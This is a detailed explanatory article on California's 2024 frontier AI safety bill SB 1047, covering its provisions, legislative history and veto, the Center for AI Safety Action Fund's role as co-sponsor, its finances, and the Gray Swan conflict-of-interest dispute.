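# Research organizations as advocates in the fight over California's SB 1047

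## The bill, its timeline and the groups that argued over it

Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) was a 2024 California bill on the safety of the largest artificial intelligence models. Its full name was the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, and its author was Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. The bill would have required companies that train such models to test them for the ability to cause disasters, and to write and follow a safety plan. Both houses of the legislature passed it in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

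The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, was one of the bill's official backers. Venture capital firms, business associations, several of the largest AI companies and some famous computer scientists opposed it. Both sides published open letters, legal analyses, cost estimates and opinion polls. Anyone can check many of their claims, such as those about whom the bill covered and what penalties it carried.

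### What the final bill required

The final text of the bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), placed duties on developers of "covered models". A model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and the computing power for it also cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A cluster of machines with a peak speed of 10^20 operations a second, the smallest kind on which the bill placed any duties, would need about twelve days at full speed to perform that many operations. Anyone who fine-tuned an existing covered model, meaning trained it further on new data, counted as its developer only if the extra training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a June hearing, described the target as models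 "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

Starting in 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have revised the computing thresholds every year. The dollar thresholds would have risen with inflation, and only the legislature could have changed them otherwise. So even if the agency had greatly lowered the computing thresholds, the bill would not have covered a model trained from scratch for less than $100 million.

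Many of the duties also extended to "covered model derivatives", meaning copies and modified versions. But the definition included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so on a literal reading a copy fine-tuned for less was neither a covered model nor a derivative. This looks like a drafting mistake, and it would have spared the original developer some responsibility for the most common kind of modification.

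The bill required developers to guard against "critical harm", which it defined narrowly. The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The definition included other harms of comparable gravity but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The bill did not cover deepfakes, biased decisions or lost jobs. When critics complained of this, Wiener answered that other bills dealt with such problems and that "you can't do everything in one bill" (Sharon Goldman, *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, Fortune, 2024).

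Before training began, the developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for critical harm, how the tests accounted for later modification by others, and under what conditions the developer would shut the model down. Its requirements had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer had met them. The developer then had to publish the protocol, redacting only what was necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets and legally confidential material, and give the Attorney General the full version on request.

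Before releasing the model or putting it to commercial use, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, release was illegal. "Reasonable care" is the ordinary standard of negligence law, and the bill gave courts some guidance on applying it. One consideration was how a company's protocol compared with those of competitors with similarly powerful models.

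The bill also required each developer to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2026 and publish a redacted copy of the audit report. The chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign an annual statement of compliance. Developers had to report safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make it work), to the Attorney General within 72 hours.

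The shutdown duty covered training and any models or derivatives that the developer controlled. Separately, operators of large computing clusters had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, ask why they needed that computing power, and be able to cut off the machines those customers were using.

The bill's whistleblower provisions reached further than its other provisions. A covered developer could not stop employees from reporting to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, or punish them for it, if they had reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking the rules or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Reports of such a risk were protected even if the model was too small to be covered and the company had broken no law. "Employee" included contractors, corporate officers and unpaid advisers working on critical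 risks. Developers also had to run an anonymous internal channel for complaints and send monthly updates to the person who complained.

The Attorney General was to enforce the bill through civil suits. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations. For a model that barely crossed the threshold, the maximum would be $10 million, then $30 million. Courts could also award damages. The bill did not require harm for an injunction, so the Attorney General could apparently have sued over a missing protocol before any harm occurred.

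The bill would also have created two public bodies. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models, including seats for the open-source community, industry, academics and weapons experts, would have approved the agency's regulations. A consortium would have planned CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research, if the legislature funded it.

### From introduction to veto

The dates and counts below come from the legislature's log of actions, as shown on FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

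| Date in 2024 | Step | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| February 7 | Wiener introduces the bill in the Senate | |
| April 2 | Senate Judiciary Committee | 9–0 |
| April 23 | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 11–0 |
| May 16 | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5–0 |
| May 21 | Full Senate | 32–1 |
| June 18 | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 8–0 |
| July 2 | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9–1 |
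| August 15 | Assembly Appropriations Committee, with major amendments | 11–3 |
| August 28 | Full Assembly | 48–16 |
| August 29 | Senate accepts the Assembly's changes | 30–9 |
| September 9 | Bill goes to the governor | |
| September 29 | Governor vetoes the bill | |

The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16, according to the roll call in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024), which lists the members on each side by name. Shirin Ghaffary (2024), reporting for Bloomberg on the evening of the vote, gave the count as 41 to 9. One possible explanation is that she reported the tally when the bill reached 41 votes, the majority it needed to pass in the 80-seat Assembly.

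The vote did not follow party lines neatly. Seven of the 16 opponents were Democrats, and two Republicans, Devon Mathis and Marie Waldron, voted yes. Opposition in the Senate also grew over the summer, from one vote against the bill in May to nine in August, although the August version was milder in several respects.

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* to the Senate, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill singled out models by their size and cost and ignored how people used them. The legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, which it had last done in 1979, according to CalMatters (2024), a nonprofit news organization. The bill's 30 votes in the Senate would have been enough, but its 48 in the Assembly were six short. Neither house held an override vote.

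Legislators amended the bill ten times between introduction and the final vote, and the early versions were considerably harsher. The March version, described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), had no $100 million minimum training cost. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model that could be expected to perform about as well on common benchmarks. Developers had to certify under penalty of perjury that a model lacked hazardous capabilities, or accept a longer list of safeguards, and a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would have received the paperwork. By June the $100 million minimum was in place and the legal standard was "reasonable assurance" that a model posed no unreasonable risk. The August amendments, which followed negotiations with industry and others, replaced that phrase with "reasonable care" and removed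 the division and the perjury clause. The criticism that the bill could cover a cheaply trained model was therefore accurate in April but false by September.

### Sponsors and action funds

In the US Congress, a bill's sponsor is the member who introduces it. In California, that legislator is called the "author", and the sponsor is whoever "developed a piece of legislation and advocates its passage", according to the official glossary quoted in California Globe's *Frequently Asked Questions about Sponsored Bills*. The sponsor is usually an outside organization that brings the idea, and often a draft, to a legislator, then supplies talking points and testimony as the bill moves through the committees. The legislator controls the text and answers to voters for it.

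Outside organizations routinely sponsor bills in California. Mary Kroeger, a political scientist at the University of North Carolina, studied committee analyses from 1993 to 2014 and found that 40 percent of the bills introduced, and more than 60 percent of those that became law, had outside sponsors. Sponsored bills were more likely to pass than similar bills without sponsors, though organizations may also choose causes and legislators that already have good prospects. Her count includes only sponsors named in the analyses. The public broadcaster KQED found that naming sponsors is optional and that, according to staff and lobbyists, legislators often refuse to do it.

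The sponsors of SB 1047 were public knowledge. The first Senate committee analysis, in April, listed all three: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Wiener's press release listed them too when the bill was on its way to the governor. Any legislator who read the paperwork knew that a group worried about AI catastrophe had helped bring the bill forward.

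The Center for AI Safety did not sponsor the bill in its own name because of federal tax law. A charity under section 501(c)(3) can take tax-deductible donations, but under the general rule lobbying may not be a "substantial part" of its activities. It can instead choose a fixed limit on lobbying spending, which depends on its budget and never exceeds $1 million a year. An organization under section 501(c)(4) may lobby without limit for its stated purpose, but its donors get no deduction. Charities that want to campaign extensively therefore often set up a separate 501(c)(4) with its own accounts, usually recognizable by the words "Action" or "Action Fund" in its name. The arrangement is legal and common across the political spectrum, but the public may not distinguish between two organizations with nearly the same name, one doing research and the other lobbying.

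### Who took part

The table lists the main groups. The companies' positions at the time of the veto come from Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), and most of the other groups' positions come from the committee analyses and Goldman.

| Group | Examples | Position | Interest in the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action, Encode Justice | For | Preventing AI disasters; curbing the power of large technology firms |
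| Venture firms | Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator | Against | Stakes in AI startups, some of which build on openly released models |
| Trade associations | California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, Chamber of Progress | Against | Members' costs and legal exposure |
| Think tanks | The Future Society (for) | Split | Influence on policy; funders with preferences of their own |
| Academics | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio (for); Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li (against) | Split | Reputation, access to models for research, in some cases company ties |
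| AI companies | Google, Meta, OpenAI (against); Anthropic (cautiously for) | Mostly against | They would have carried the duties |

Some of these groups changed their positions. In April, the Senate Judiciary Committee still listed "a host of tech companies" among the bill's supporters, and the organized opposition came from the Chamber of Progress and a coalition of industry associations. In July, Goldman reported that Anthropic, an AI company known for its attention to safety, had stepped back from the bill and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought such regulation premature. After the August amendments, Anthropic gave the bill lukewarm support. The trade associations' position hardly changed. In its last appeal before the Assembly vote, the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), the coalition wrote that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could repair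 the bill, and called for a national approach.

Several people also belong in more than one row of the table. Yann LeCun, a leading opponent, was both a Turing Award-winning researcher and Meta's chief scientist. Dan Hendrycks led the Center for AI Safety and advised xAI, the AI company of Elon Musk, who cautiously supported the bill. Everyone in the table had something at stake, including the nonprofits, whose standing and fundraising depend on people taking the dangers of AI seriously. These interests are useful mainly for deciding which claims to check first.

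### Issue advocates and honest brokers

In his 2007 book *The Honest Broker*, the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. describes several roles that experts can take in political disputes. An issue advocate uses expertise to argue for a particular choice and so tries to narrow the options. An honest broker explains the range of choices and their likely consequences, then leaves the decision to the people with the authority to make it. Pielke considers both roles legitimate, but he objects to experts who press for one option while presenting themselves as merely reporting the science. By these definitions, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund was an open issue advocate because it publicly sponsored the bill. Honest brokers are harder to find in the record. Legislative committee staff would be natural candidates because their analyses are meant to inform members of every party, but the June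 analysis called the bill's risk assessments "the bare minimum that Californians should expect" of the industry.

### Credibility and accuracy

In the fight over SB 1047, people often answered a claim with a remark about who had made it, though an audience's trust in a source doesn't determine whether the source is right. Garry Tan, the chief executive of Y Combinator, replied "EA just doing EA things" to a list of the bill's supporters who had ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement much concerned with AI risk. Hendrycks told Bloomberg that venture capitalists would probably oppose the bill whatever was in it. Even if both remarks were fair, they gave legislators no information about the bill's text.

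The "kill switch" dispute was about SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to fully shut down their models. Some AI developers publish their models' weights so that anyone can download, run and modify them. Many people in this open-source community feared that the bill would force them to build in a switch that could turn off every copy. Nobody can do that once other people have the weights on their own machines, so the requirement would in effect have banned open release. This fear was common enough that the Assembly privacy committee responded to it in June. The committee assured the open-source community that downloaded models would contain no such switch, because developers had to be able to shut down only the models they controlled.

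The committee was plainly right about the final text, which applies the words "controlled by a developer" to both models and their derivatives. The June text was less clear. The committee's own summary of it defined full shutdown as stopping the training of a covered model, "a covered model", and all derivatives "controlled by a developer", so the limiting words appeared only at the end. The committee's reading was still the better one, because an unmodified copy counted as a derivative, but programmers who worried about the June draft had some basis in its wording. The Senate Judiciary Committee had itself used the alarming phrase "kill switch" to explain full shutdown in April, in a largely favorable analysis, so the phrase did not come only from opponents. The committee that summarized the June text was the more credible source and was right about what the bill's author meant, but it was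 somewhat more confident than the wording allowed.

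## The Center for AI Safety Action Fund as co-sponsor

The Center for AI Safety does technical research on AI, supports people who want to enter the field, and promotes safety standards. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, was well known to AI researchers for MMLU, an exam-style test that companies used for years to compare language models. The center reached a much wider public in May 2023, when it published a one-sentence statement saying that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. By February 2024 the center's lobbying arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, was co-sponsoring SB 1047.

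### How the research group acquired a lobbying arm

Wiener took an interest in AI risk before he had any sponsors. Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's senior policy counsel, told 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit with a podcast on AI risk, that the senator became interested through conversations in San Francisco, where people discuss the subject at social gatherings. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who supported the bill, similarly writes on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that Wiener attended "A.I. salons" in the city and that Alexander's ex-girlfriend explained AI risk to the senator in his office. In September 2023 Wiener introduced SB 294, an "intent bill", which states what a legislator hopes to do without yet imposing duties on anyone.

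By then the Action Fund already existed, having formed in July 2023, according to data from its first tax return on the nonprofit data website Intellispect. In May 2024, on Cognitive Revolution's *Emergency Pod*, a podcast episode about the bill, Calvin said that policymakers, including Wiener, had been sending the center inquiries. The center wanted an organization that could work on policy more directly than he said a charity could.

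That was a slight overstatement. The center took in $10.2 million in 2024, according to Lucidodata's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, and a charity that spent that much could choose a lobbying limit of about $660,000 a year. The Action Fund paid outside lobbyists less than that in 2024, but staff time also counts toward the limit, and a campaign in both Sacramento and Washington could have reached it quickly.

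Accounts of the order of events differ slightly. Pirate Wires, a technology publication critical of the bill, corrected its July 2024 article after Calvin told its editors that the center created the fund after Wiener "approached us about being a co-sponsor". In the corrected article, Wiener contacted the center, the center set up the fund, and Wiener then invited the fund to co-sponsor. Calvin told 80,000 Hours that the invitation followed the intent bill, which fits the corrected article better than his own remark to the editors. The difference matters mainly to anyone who suspects the center created the fund for this one bill. The fund's 2023 return described a broader purpose, promoting state and federal policies that reduce "societal-scale risks" from AI, and the fund had registered to lobby in Washington by September 2023.

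In every account, Wiener approached the center, though nearly all the evidence comes from Calvin. People worried about AI had also been talking informally to Wiener for some time.

The other two sponsors were Encode Justice, a youth group that teenagers founded to give young people a say in AI policy, and Economic Security California Action, a progressive group concerned with who benefits from the economy. Alexander, relying on anonymous supporters of the bill, credits Economic Security California Action with the idea for CalCompute and writes that "someone made some kind of deal" to combine its wishes with those of the safety advocates. He gets both final vote counts slightly wrong, so his details need some caution. But his account fits what the group's director, Teri Olle, said when Wiener introduced the bill. She talked about CalCompute and the few corporations that dominate the market,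 and did not mention catastrophe.

### Who wrote the bill

Pirate Wires wrote that the Action Fund had written the bill "in all but name". It cited the May podcast, in which Calvin said that the sponsors provided "technical advising" and suggested language, while Wiener and his legislative director made the final decisions. The article quoted this denial but suggested that the difference between advising on the bill and writing it might be "an issue of semantics".

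In August, Calvin described a larger role for the sponsors. He told 80,000 Hours that they had put "additional technical meat on the bones" of Wiener's intentions. He also said that Wiener, unlike some legislators, did not leave the details to staff and outside groups.

Calvin had an obvious reason to play down the fund's part, so evidence from other people is more useful. In June, the staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection relied on "the author and sponsors" to explain the purpose of an exemption in the definition of critical harm. A podcast page from Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Legislating Artificial Intelligence* introduces Thomas Woodside of the Action Fund and Sunny Gandhi of Encode as people who worked on the bill, and lists amending it in response to feedback among the experiences they discuss. Wiener, angry at the veto, said that "some of the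 leading AI minds on the planet" had crafted the bill. He may have meant Bengio and other academics as much as the sponsors, but he was not claiming to have written it alone.

The fund did not write the whole bill. CalCompute seems to have come from another sponsor. Legislators also changed the text a great deal after Wiener introduced it, and some of the most important changes came from committees. The Assembly privacy committee's June amendments removed developers' option of certifying a model as harmless before training it, let a state office revise the computing thresholds, and put a new five-member board in charge of that office. They also made outside audits compulsory from 2028, whereas the previous text had only an optional scheme to accredit auditors. The compulsory audits, on which Pirate Wires partly based its charge that Hendrycks could profit through his company Gray Swan, therefore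 came from a legislative committee.

The sponsors probably helped draft the technical core of the February bill, under a senator who followed the details, and committees and companies then reshaped it. That would make their role larger than "technical advising" suggests but smaller than "in all but name" implies. No known early draft shows who proposed which clause. California sponsors often do this kind of work, and the article would have been fairer if it had mentioned that.

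### The public campaign

The Action Fund campaigned under its own name from the start. The February press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office announcing the bill, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Systems*, named all three sponsors and quoted a representative of each. According to Pirate Wires, Hendrycks soon posted a long thread on social media explaining and defending the bill's provisions. The thread linked to a page, paid for by the fund, that urged visitors to contact their legislators. Hendrycks testified for the bill before the Assembly Judiciary Committee on July 2.

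The fund also wrote to legislators on the privacy committee. In its letter, the fund warned of danger to Californians and to national security, but gave as much space to the benefits of AI and to "leveling the playing field" for academics and startups. The passage the committee printed does not mention extinction.

Calvin did much of the fund's explaining of the bill, including to skeptical audiences. In the May podcast he debated Dean Ball of the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented think tank at George Mason University. Ball argued that a central regulator would attract industries trying to keep AI out of their markets, and that a California law would do nothing about foreign attackers. The two debated again in August, after the amendments, on Cognitive Revolution's *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047*. The fund also commissioned opinion polling.

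In June the committee listed 39 supporters, including the sponsors. A few were well-known general organizations, such as the state council of the Service Employees International Union, but many were AI startups or AI safety groups, including student clubs at Harvard and MIT. By September the coalition had grown to include actors, several more unions and the National Organization for Women. *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), a joint press release by Wiener and the sponsors, gives the final tally of supporters and reports more than 4,000 calls to the governor's office that month.

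According to Ball, Encode recruited more than a hundred members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Ball complained that the actors disliked AI in general and knew little about catastrophic risk. Lobbying campaigns normally include supporters with different motives, but the actors' signatures are weak evidence about whether the bill would have prevented disasters.

Elon Musk's endorsement is the part of the campaign most often credited to Hendrycks, who was well placed to make the case as an adviser to xAI. But Alexander is only guessing when he writes "I imagine Hendrycks gets a lot of the credit", and direct evidence is lacking. Musk also had his own views on AI, and had signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Pluribus News reported that Musk "tepidly endorsed" the bill on X, but the sponsors' September press release presented his endorsement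 as praise.

### Money

The Action Fund grew quickly. Its 2024 tax return, as published by the data site Siviq, makes the comparison with its first half-year possible.

| | July–December 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $718,870 | $3,577,153 |
| Spending | $139,139 | $2,394,762 |
| Fees to outside lobbyists | $0 | $501,237 |
| Legal fees | $16,415 | $476,914 |
| Employees | 2 | 4 |

The $501,237 is the best available figure for the fund's lobbying, but it is not the cost of the SB 1047 campaign. It combines state and federal work and excludes the time of the fund's own staff, such as Calvin, who earned about $132,000. The fund also reported $765,098 in fees for other services but did not describe them in the main accounts. It classified nearly all its legal fees as program work instead of administration. Some of those legal fees may have paid for help with drafting, but they could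 equally have gone to other policy projects.

The fund's donors remain unknown because the public version of its return withholds their names, as is usual for organizations of this type. Pirate Wires reported that the research center had received about $10 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation closely associated with effective altruism, but a grant to the charity is not a grant to its lobbying arm. Critics sometimes conflated the two. *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, an August 2024 article in the newsletter From the New World, said that "Doomer billionaires" were paying the salaries of the bill's co-sponsor, which it called simply the Center for AI Safety. That may be true of the Action Fund too, but the published filings don't show who funds it.

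The fund was open about what it wanted and did, but legislators had no tax return showing its total budget when they voted. According to Cause IQ, another nonprofit database, the Internal Revenue Service received the fund's first return on November 15, 2024, almost seven weeks after the veto. The fund signed its return for 2024, the year of the campaign, in November 2025.

### The extinction statement as evidence

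The staff of the Assembly privacy committee named the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as a sponsor on the second page of their June 2024 analysis. On page 13, in a passage on "existential risks", they quoted the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement in full and listed its most famous signatories. They concluded that "the need to respond to these potential harms now is evident". They did not mention that the center had set up the Action Fund, or that Hendrycks led both organizations.

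An attentive reader would probably have guessed that the fund and the center were connected. Their names differ by two words, and the fund's name appears again near the end, above its letter and in the list of supporters. People on both sides of the fight treated the two as one body. Alexander, a supporter, and From the New World, an opponent, both list the "Center for AI Safety" as a sponsor. The organizations did little to prevent this. The fund gave the center's web address, safe.ai, on its tax return and used it for press inquiries about the bill. On the same return, it reported having no related organization. That answer may be correct, because the question concerns formal control and Hendrycks held one of the two seats on the fund's board, but it would not help anyone trace the connection.

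A reader who skimmed the analysis, or started at the section on risk, could easily have missed the link. How much that mattered depends on what the statement was supposed to prove. It was sound evidence that prominent scientists and executives took the risk of extinction seriously, whoever published it, because its authority comes from its signatories, several of whom had no stake in the center's lobbying.

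The statement was much weaker evidence for the bill. It proposes no policy, and OpenAI and Google, which employed two of the executives the committee listed, opposed SB 1047. The committee also introduced the statement as a warning about "unethical AI development", which narrows its meaning, since it does not attribute the risk to unethical conduct. The committee could easily have added a footnote on the link between the center and the sponsor.

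### Supporters' claims that critics called misleading

The best-known complaint concerns how the sponsor described the removal of the Frontier Model Division in August. From the New World reported that the sponsor advertised it as "Elimination of the Frontier Model Division". The newsletter called this headline "clearly misleading", saying that the state had merely renamed the division the Board of Frontier Models.

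The newsletter was wrong about the renaming, since the June text already contained both bodies, with the division working under the board. The August text removed the division and expanded the board from five seats to nine. But the critics had a point about substance, because the division's power to revise the computing thresholds passed to the Government Operations Agency, which would have housed the division. California would have lost a specialized office but kept most of the power to decide which models the bill covered.

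The press release on the amendments acknowledged that some functions had moved to the agency, so only someone who read just the headline would have been misled. Calvin told 80,000 Hours that the change was made because Anthropic doubted that California could find the money and technical staff for a new regulator, and because the state had a severe budget deficit. Neither reason suggests that the sponsors had given up on having the state update the rules.

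On the day Wiener introduced the bill, his office made a less defensible claim, that the bill's duties applied only to a "handful of extremely large AI developers" and that startups would have no new obligations. The bill did not yet contain the $100 million minimum, so the claim depended on a forecast that training such a large model would cost that much. If costs had fallen, a startup could have come under the bill. A later amendment added the minimum, which made the original claim largely true.

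Calvin's description of the bill as "remarkably modest" is harder to check. He supported it with a fair list of what the bill left out: licensing, strict liability (responsibility for harm regardless of care) and government testing of models. But in the same answer he called it "a similarly sized thing" to the European Union's AI Act, one of the most extensive technology laws anywhere. Both descriptions can be true, because he was apparently comparing the importance of the two steps, given that the United States had no binding law of this kind, rather than the burden on companies. Still, opponents who feared a first step toward heavier regulation could fairly have quoted the second description.

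The most exaggerated claim came after the veto, when Wiener and the sponsors issued a joint release describing "a broad bipartisan coalition" that included "the California legislature" and "77% of California voters". The 77% came from an opinion poll, and answering a poll does not make someone a member of a coalition. In the legislature, 25 of the 120 members had voted no.

### New sponsors in 2025

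In the same release, Calvin promised that the Action Fund would keep "advocating fiercely for AI safety in California". The next year Wiener introduced SB 53, a narrower AI safety bill that became law. Its sponsors were Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project, according to a September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). The Action Fund was not among them. The committee gave no reason, and neither Wiener nor the fund seems to have given one publicly.

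The fund may not have returned as a sponsor because its reputation was damaged. Opponents had attacked it more than the other two sponsors, both of which returned. The fund's interests may also have shifted. Its early tax returns mentioned reducing societal-scale risks through state and federal policy. In 2026 its website described its purpose as maintaining US leadership in AI and protecting against national security threats, which are mostly federal matters.

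By 2025 Calvin was general counsel at Encode and Woodside had co-founded the Secure AI Project, so two of SB 53's three sponsors employed former Action Fund staff who had worked on the vetoed SB 1047. It is unclear from published sources whether the fund withdrew because its California specialists had left, or they left because it was withdrawing.

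## The conflict-of-interest allegation over Gray Swan

In July 2024, about two weeks after SB 1047 passed its second Assembly committee, critics accused Dan Hendrycks of standing to profit from it. He directed the Center for AI Safety and had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells AI security products. A conflict of interest exists when a person's private stake could bias their judgment, whether or not it does. Gray Swan announced within days that Hendrycks would give up his stake, but people kept disagreeing about what his decision proved.

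### Nine days in July

Gray Swan launched publicly on July 16. Its first products were Shade, a tool for testing AI models, and Cygnet, a language model designed to resist misuse. Its website listed Hendrycks as "Co-founder & Chief Strategy Advisor". His ties to xAI and Open Philanthropy were already public, and Fortune (2024) had mentioned both the day before the launch. But according to Pirate Wires, Gray Swan had been operating without publicity while he campaigned for the bill.

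Some people immediately saw a conflict of interest, and Hendrycks replied to them online on Wednesday. He wrote that the bill's audits were more like those of the accounting firm PwC, which check "did you actually do the stuff you said you did", than audits that check "was your testing good enough?" In another reply, he said that Gray Swan had no intention or plan to offer the audits the bill required, and that he was not involved in any such work there or elsewhere.

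Gorrell (2024) made the fullest version of the accusation on July 19 in *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA's AI Bill*, an article for Pirate Wires. He quoted both replies and called them "unclear at best, disingenuous at worst". He also objected that Hendrycks had described himself as an adviser when the company's website called him a co-founder.

Gray Swan (2024) responded on July 25 that it held no position on SB 1047, that it was not and would not become a compliance auditor, and that its business did not depend on the bill. It said Hendrycks would divest his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser without equity. The statement described him as one of the company's advisers and never as its co-founder, although its title referred to news of the founding team.

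### Audits and testing tools

The accusation rests on three claims:

1. SB 1047 would have made AI developers pay for audits or testing tools.
2. Gray Swan would have sold them.
3. Gray Swan's co-founder helped shape the bill.

If all three are true, Hendrycks could have profited from a market he helped create.

By July the bill required outside audits, and it had required testing even earlier. The April 16 text required developers to describe specific tests for hazardous capabilities. The tests had to allow for modifications by "third-party experts intending to demonstrate those abilities", which is close to a description of what a company like Gray Swan does. The final bill kept the duty to test but no longer mentioned outside experts.

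Still, the bill would have created less new business than this suggests. It covered only the developers of the most expensive models. At the June 18 hearing, Wiener said that the large labs all claimed to be doing such safety evaluations already or planning to, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024). If they were telling the truth, they would have paid for much of this testing anyway. The law would mainly have stopped them from cutting back later under pressure for profits, which was Wiener's argument for passing it. Gray Swan could also find customers without SB 1047. Pirate Wires reported that it had already won a contract worth about £129,000 from the British government, partly for measuring offensive cyber capabilities. That contract also makes it harder to argue that the company's work was unrelated to the dangers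 the bill addressed.

Hendrycks's distinction between two kinds of audits was partly right. The June text required safety protocols that an outsider could check a developer's conduct against, and PwC does that sort of checking. But the auditor also had to certify compliance with the law itself, which required tests "sufficient to provide reasonable assurance" that the model posed no unreasonable risk. An auditor probably could not have certified that without judging whether the testing was good enough.

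The final bill had the same mixture. Auditors would have assessed in detail the developer's internal controls, as in ordinary corporate auditing, but also the developer's steps to comply with the whole section, including the duty to take reasonable care in testing. A state agency would have written binding audit rules, which would probably have determined how closely auditors examined the tests themselves. Since Hendrycks said only that the audits were "more" of the PwC type, his description is defensible.

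Gray Swan's promise never to become an auditor also addressed only part of the critics' concern. Pirate Wires argued that a firm like PwC could do an audit only with data already collected by a tool like Shade. That goes too far, because developers could have used their own tests and the bill did not prescribe any particular tool. But a company that had to show that its testing was careful would have been a natural customer for a testing tool, whoever did the audit. Gray Swan may also have given up little by making the promise, since the final bill required independent audits and a firm that had sold a developer its testing tools would have been an awkward choice to audit the results.

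The third claim is harder to establish for Hendrycks than for the Action Fund. The Action Fund probably helped draft the bill, but no published document connects Hendrycks personally with a particular clause.

Pirate Wires added that Hendrycks could gain "outsized power" over AI by setting safety standards and controlling how they were enforced. This was the article's weakest claim, because under the bill the state would have issued the guidance and set the rules for auditors. A popular testing tool could have had some influence, since developers would have had to consider industry best practices, but that falls well short of control. Pirate Wires also withdrew a statement that the proposed Frontier Model Division could designate auditors. The retraction may have been unnecessary, since the June text did have the division accrediting them.

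### Where the mandatory audits came from

The table shows how the audit requirement changed.

| Version | What developers had to do | Role of the state |
|---|---|---|
| April 16 | Conduct audits, using third parties "as appropriate" | Run an optional accreditation scheme for outside certifiers |
| June, with committee amendments | From 2028, obtain a certificate from an accredited auditor before release | Accredit the auditors |
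| Final | From 2026, hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted report | Write binding rules for audits |

The main change came from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which described it in its June analysis. That analysis had been public for a month when Pirate Wires published its article, which presented mandatory audits as part of a bill that the Action Fund had in effect written.

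This badly weakens the idea that the sponsor wrote the bill to create a market for itself. The text on which the sponsors had the most influence let developers decide whether to bring in outside auditors, so it did not guarantee auditors any business. A legislative committee whose members had no known connection with Gray Swan was largely responsible for the market that worried Pirate Wires.

The committee also had a plausible reason of its own to require outside audits. Its analysis opens with a letter from current and former employees of AI companies, who warned that the companies have strong financial incentives to avoid oversight. The committee ended self-certification by developers in the same amendments. Outside audits follow naturally from the same concern, although the analysis never gives a reason for requiring them.

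It is unclear who suggested making audits mandatory. Committee staff had discussed at least one other clause with Wiener and the sponsors, so someone at the Action Fund could have asked for mandatory audits, or welcomed them when the staff proposed them. At the hearing, Wiener accepted the committee's amendments as a package, without discussing audits, and thanked the staff for "working very intensively" on the bill. A later version brought the starting date for audits forward by two years, to January 2026, a year before the deadline for the state's auditing rules. The published versions don't show who wanted that change.

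Outside audits had support in Sacramento beyond SB 1047. In September 2026, according to CIO Dive, Newsom signed SB 813, on how independent organizations can assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell the audits that AB 1405 covers, according to CalMatters' digest. Such rules are useful against auditors who are too close to their clients, but they would do little about the problem critics saw in Hendrycks, an advocate with a stake in a company that a law might help.

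### What the divestment repaired

Giving up his stake removed Hendrycks's most direct conflict of interest, since he would no longer profit if the bill became law and Gray Swan prospered as a result. The company announced his decision a month before the Assembly vote, when the bill had a good chance of passing and any boost to the company's value was still to come. That counts against the theory that he supported SB 1047 for the money.

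Hendrycks testified for the bill on July 2, before he divested and two weeks before Gray Swan's public launch. It is unclear whether he had told Wiener or the committee about the company. If he hadn't, legislators had no chance to take his stake into account, and the failure to disclose it would be a more serious fault than owning the shares.

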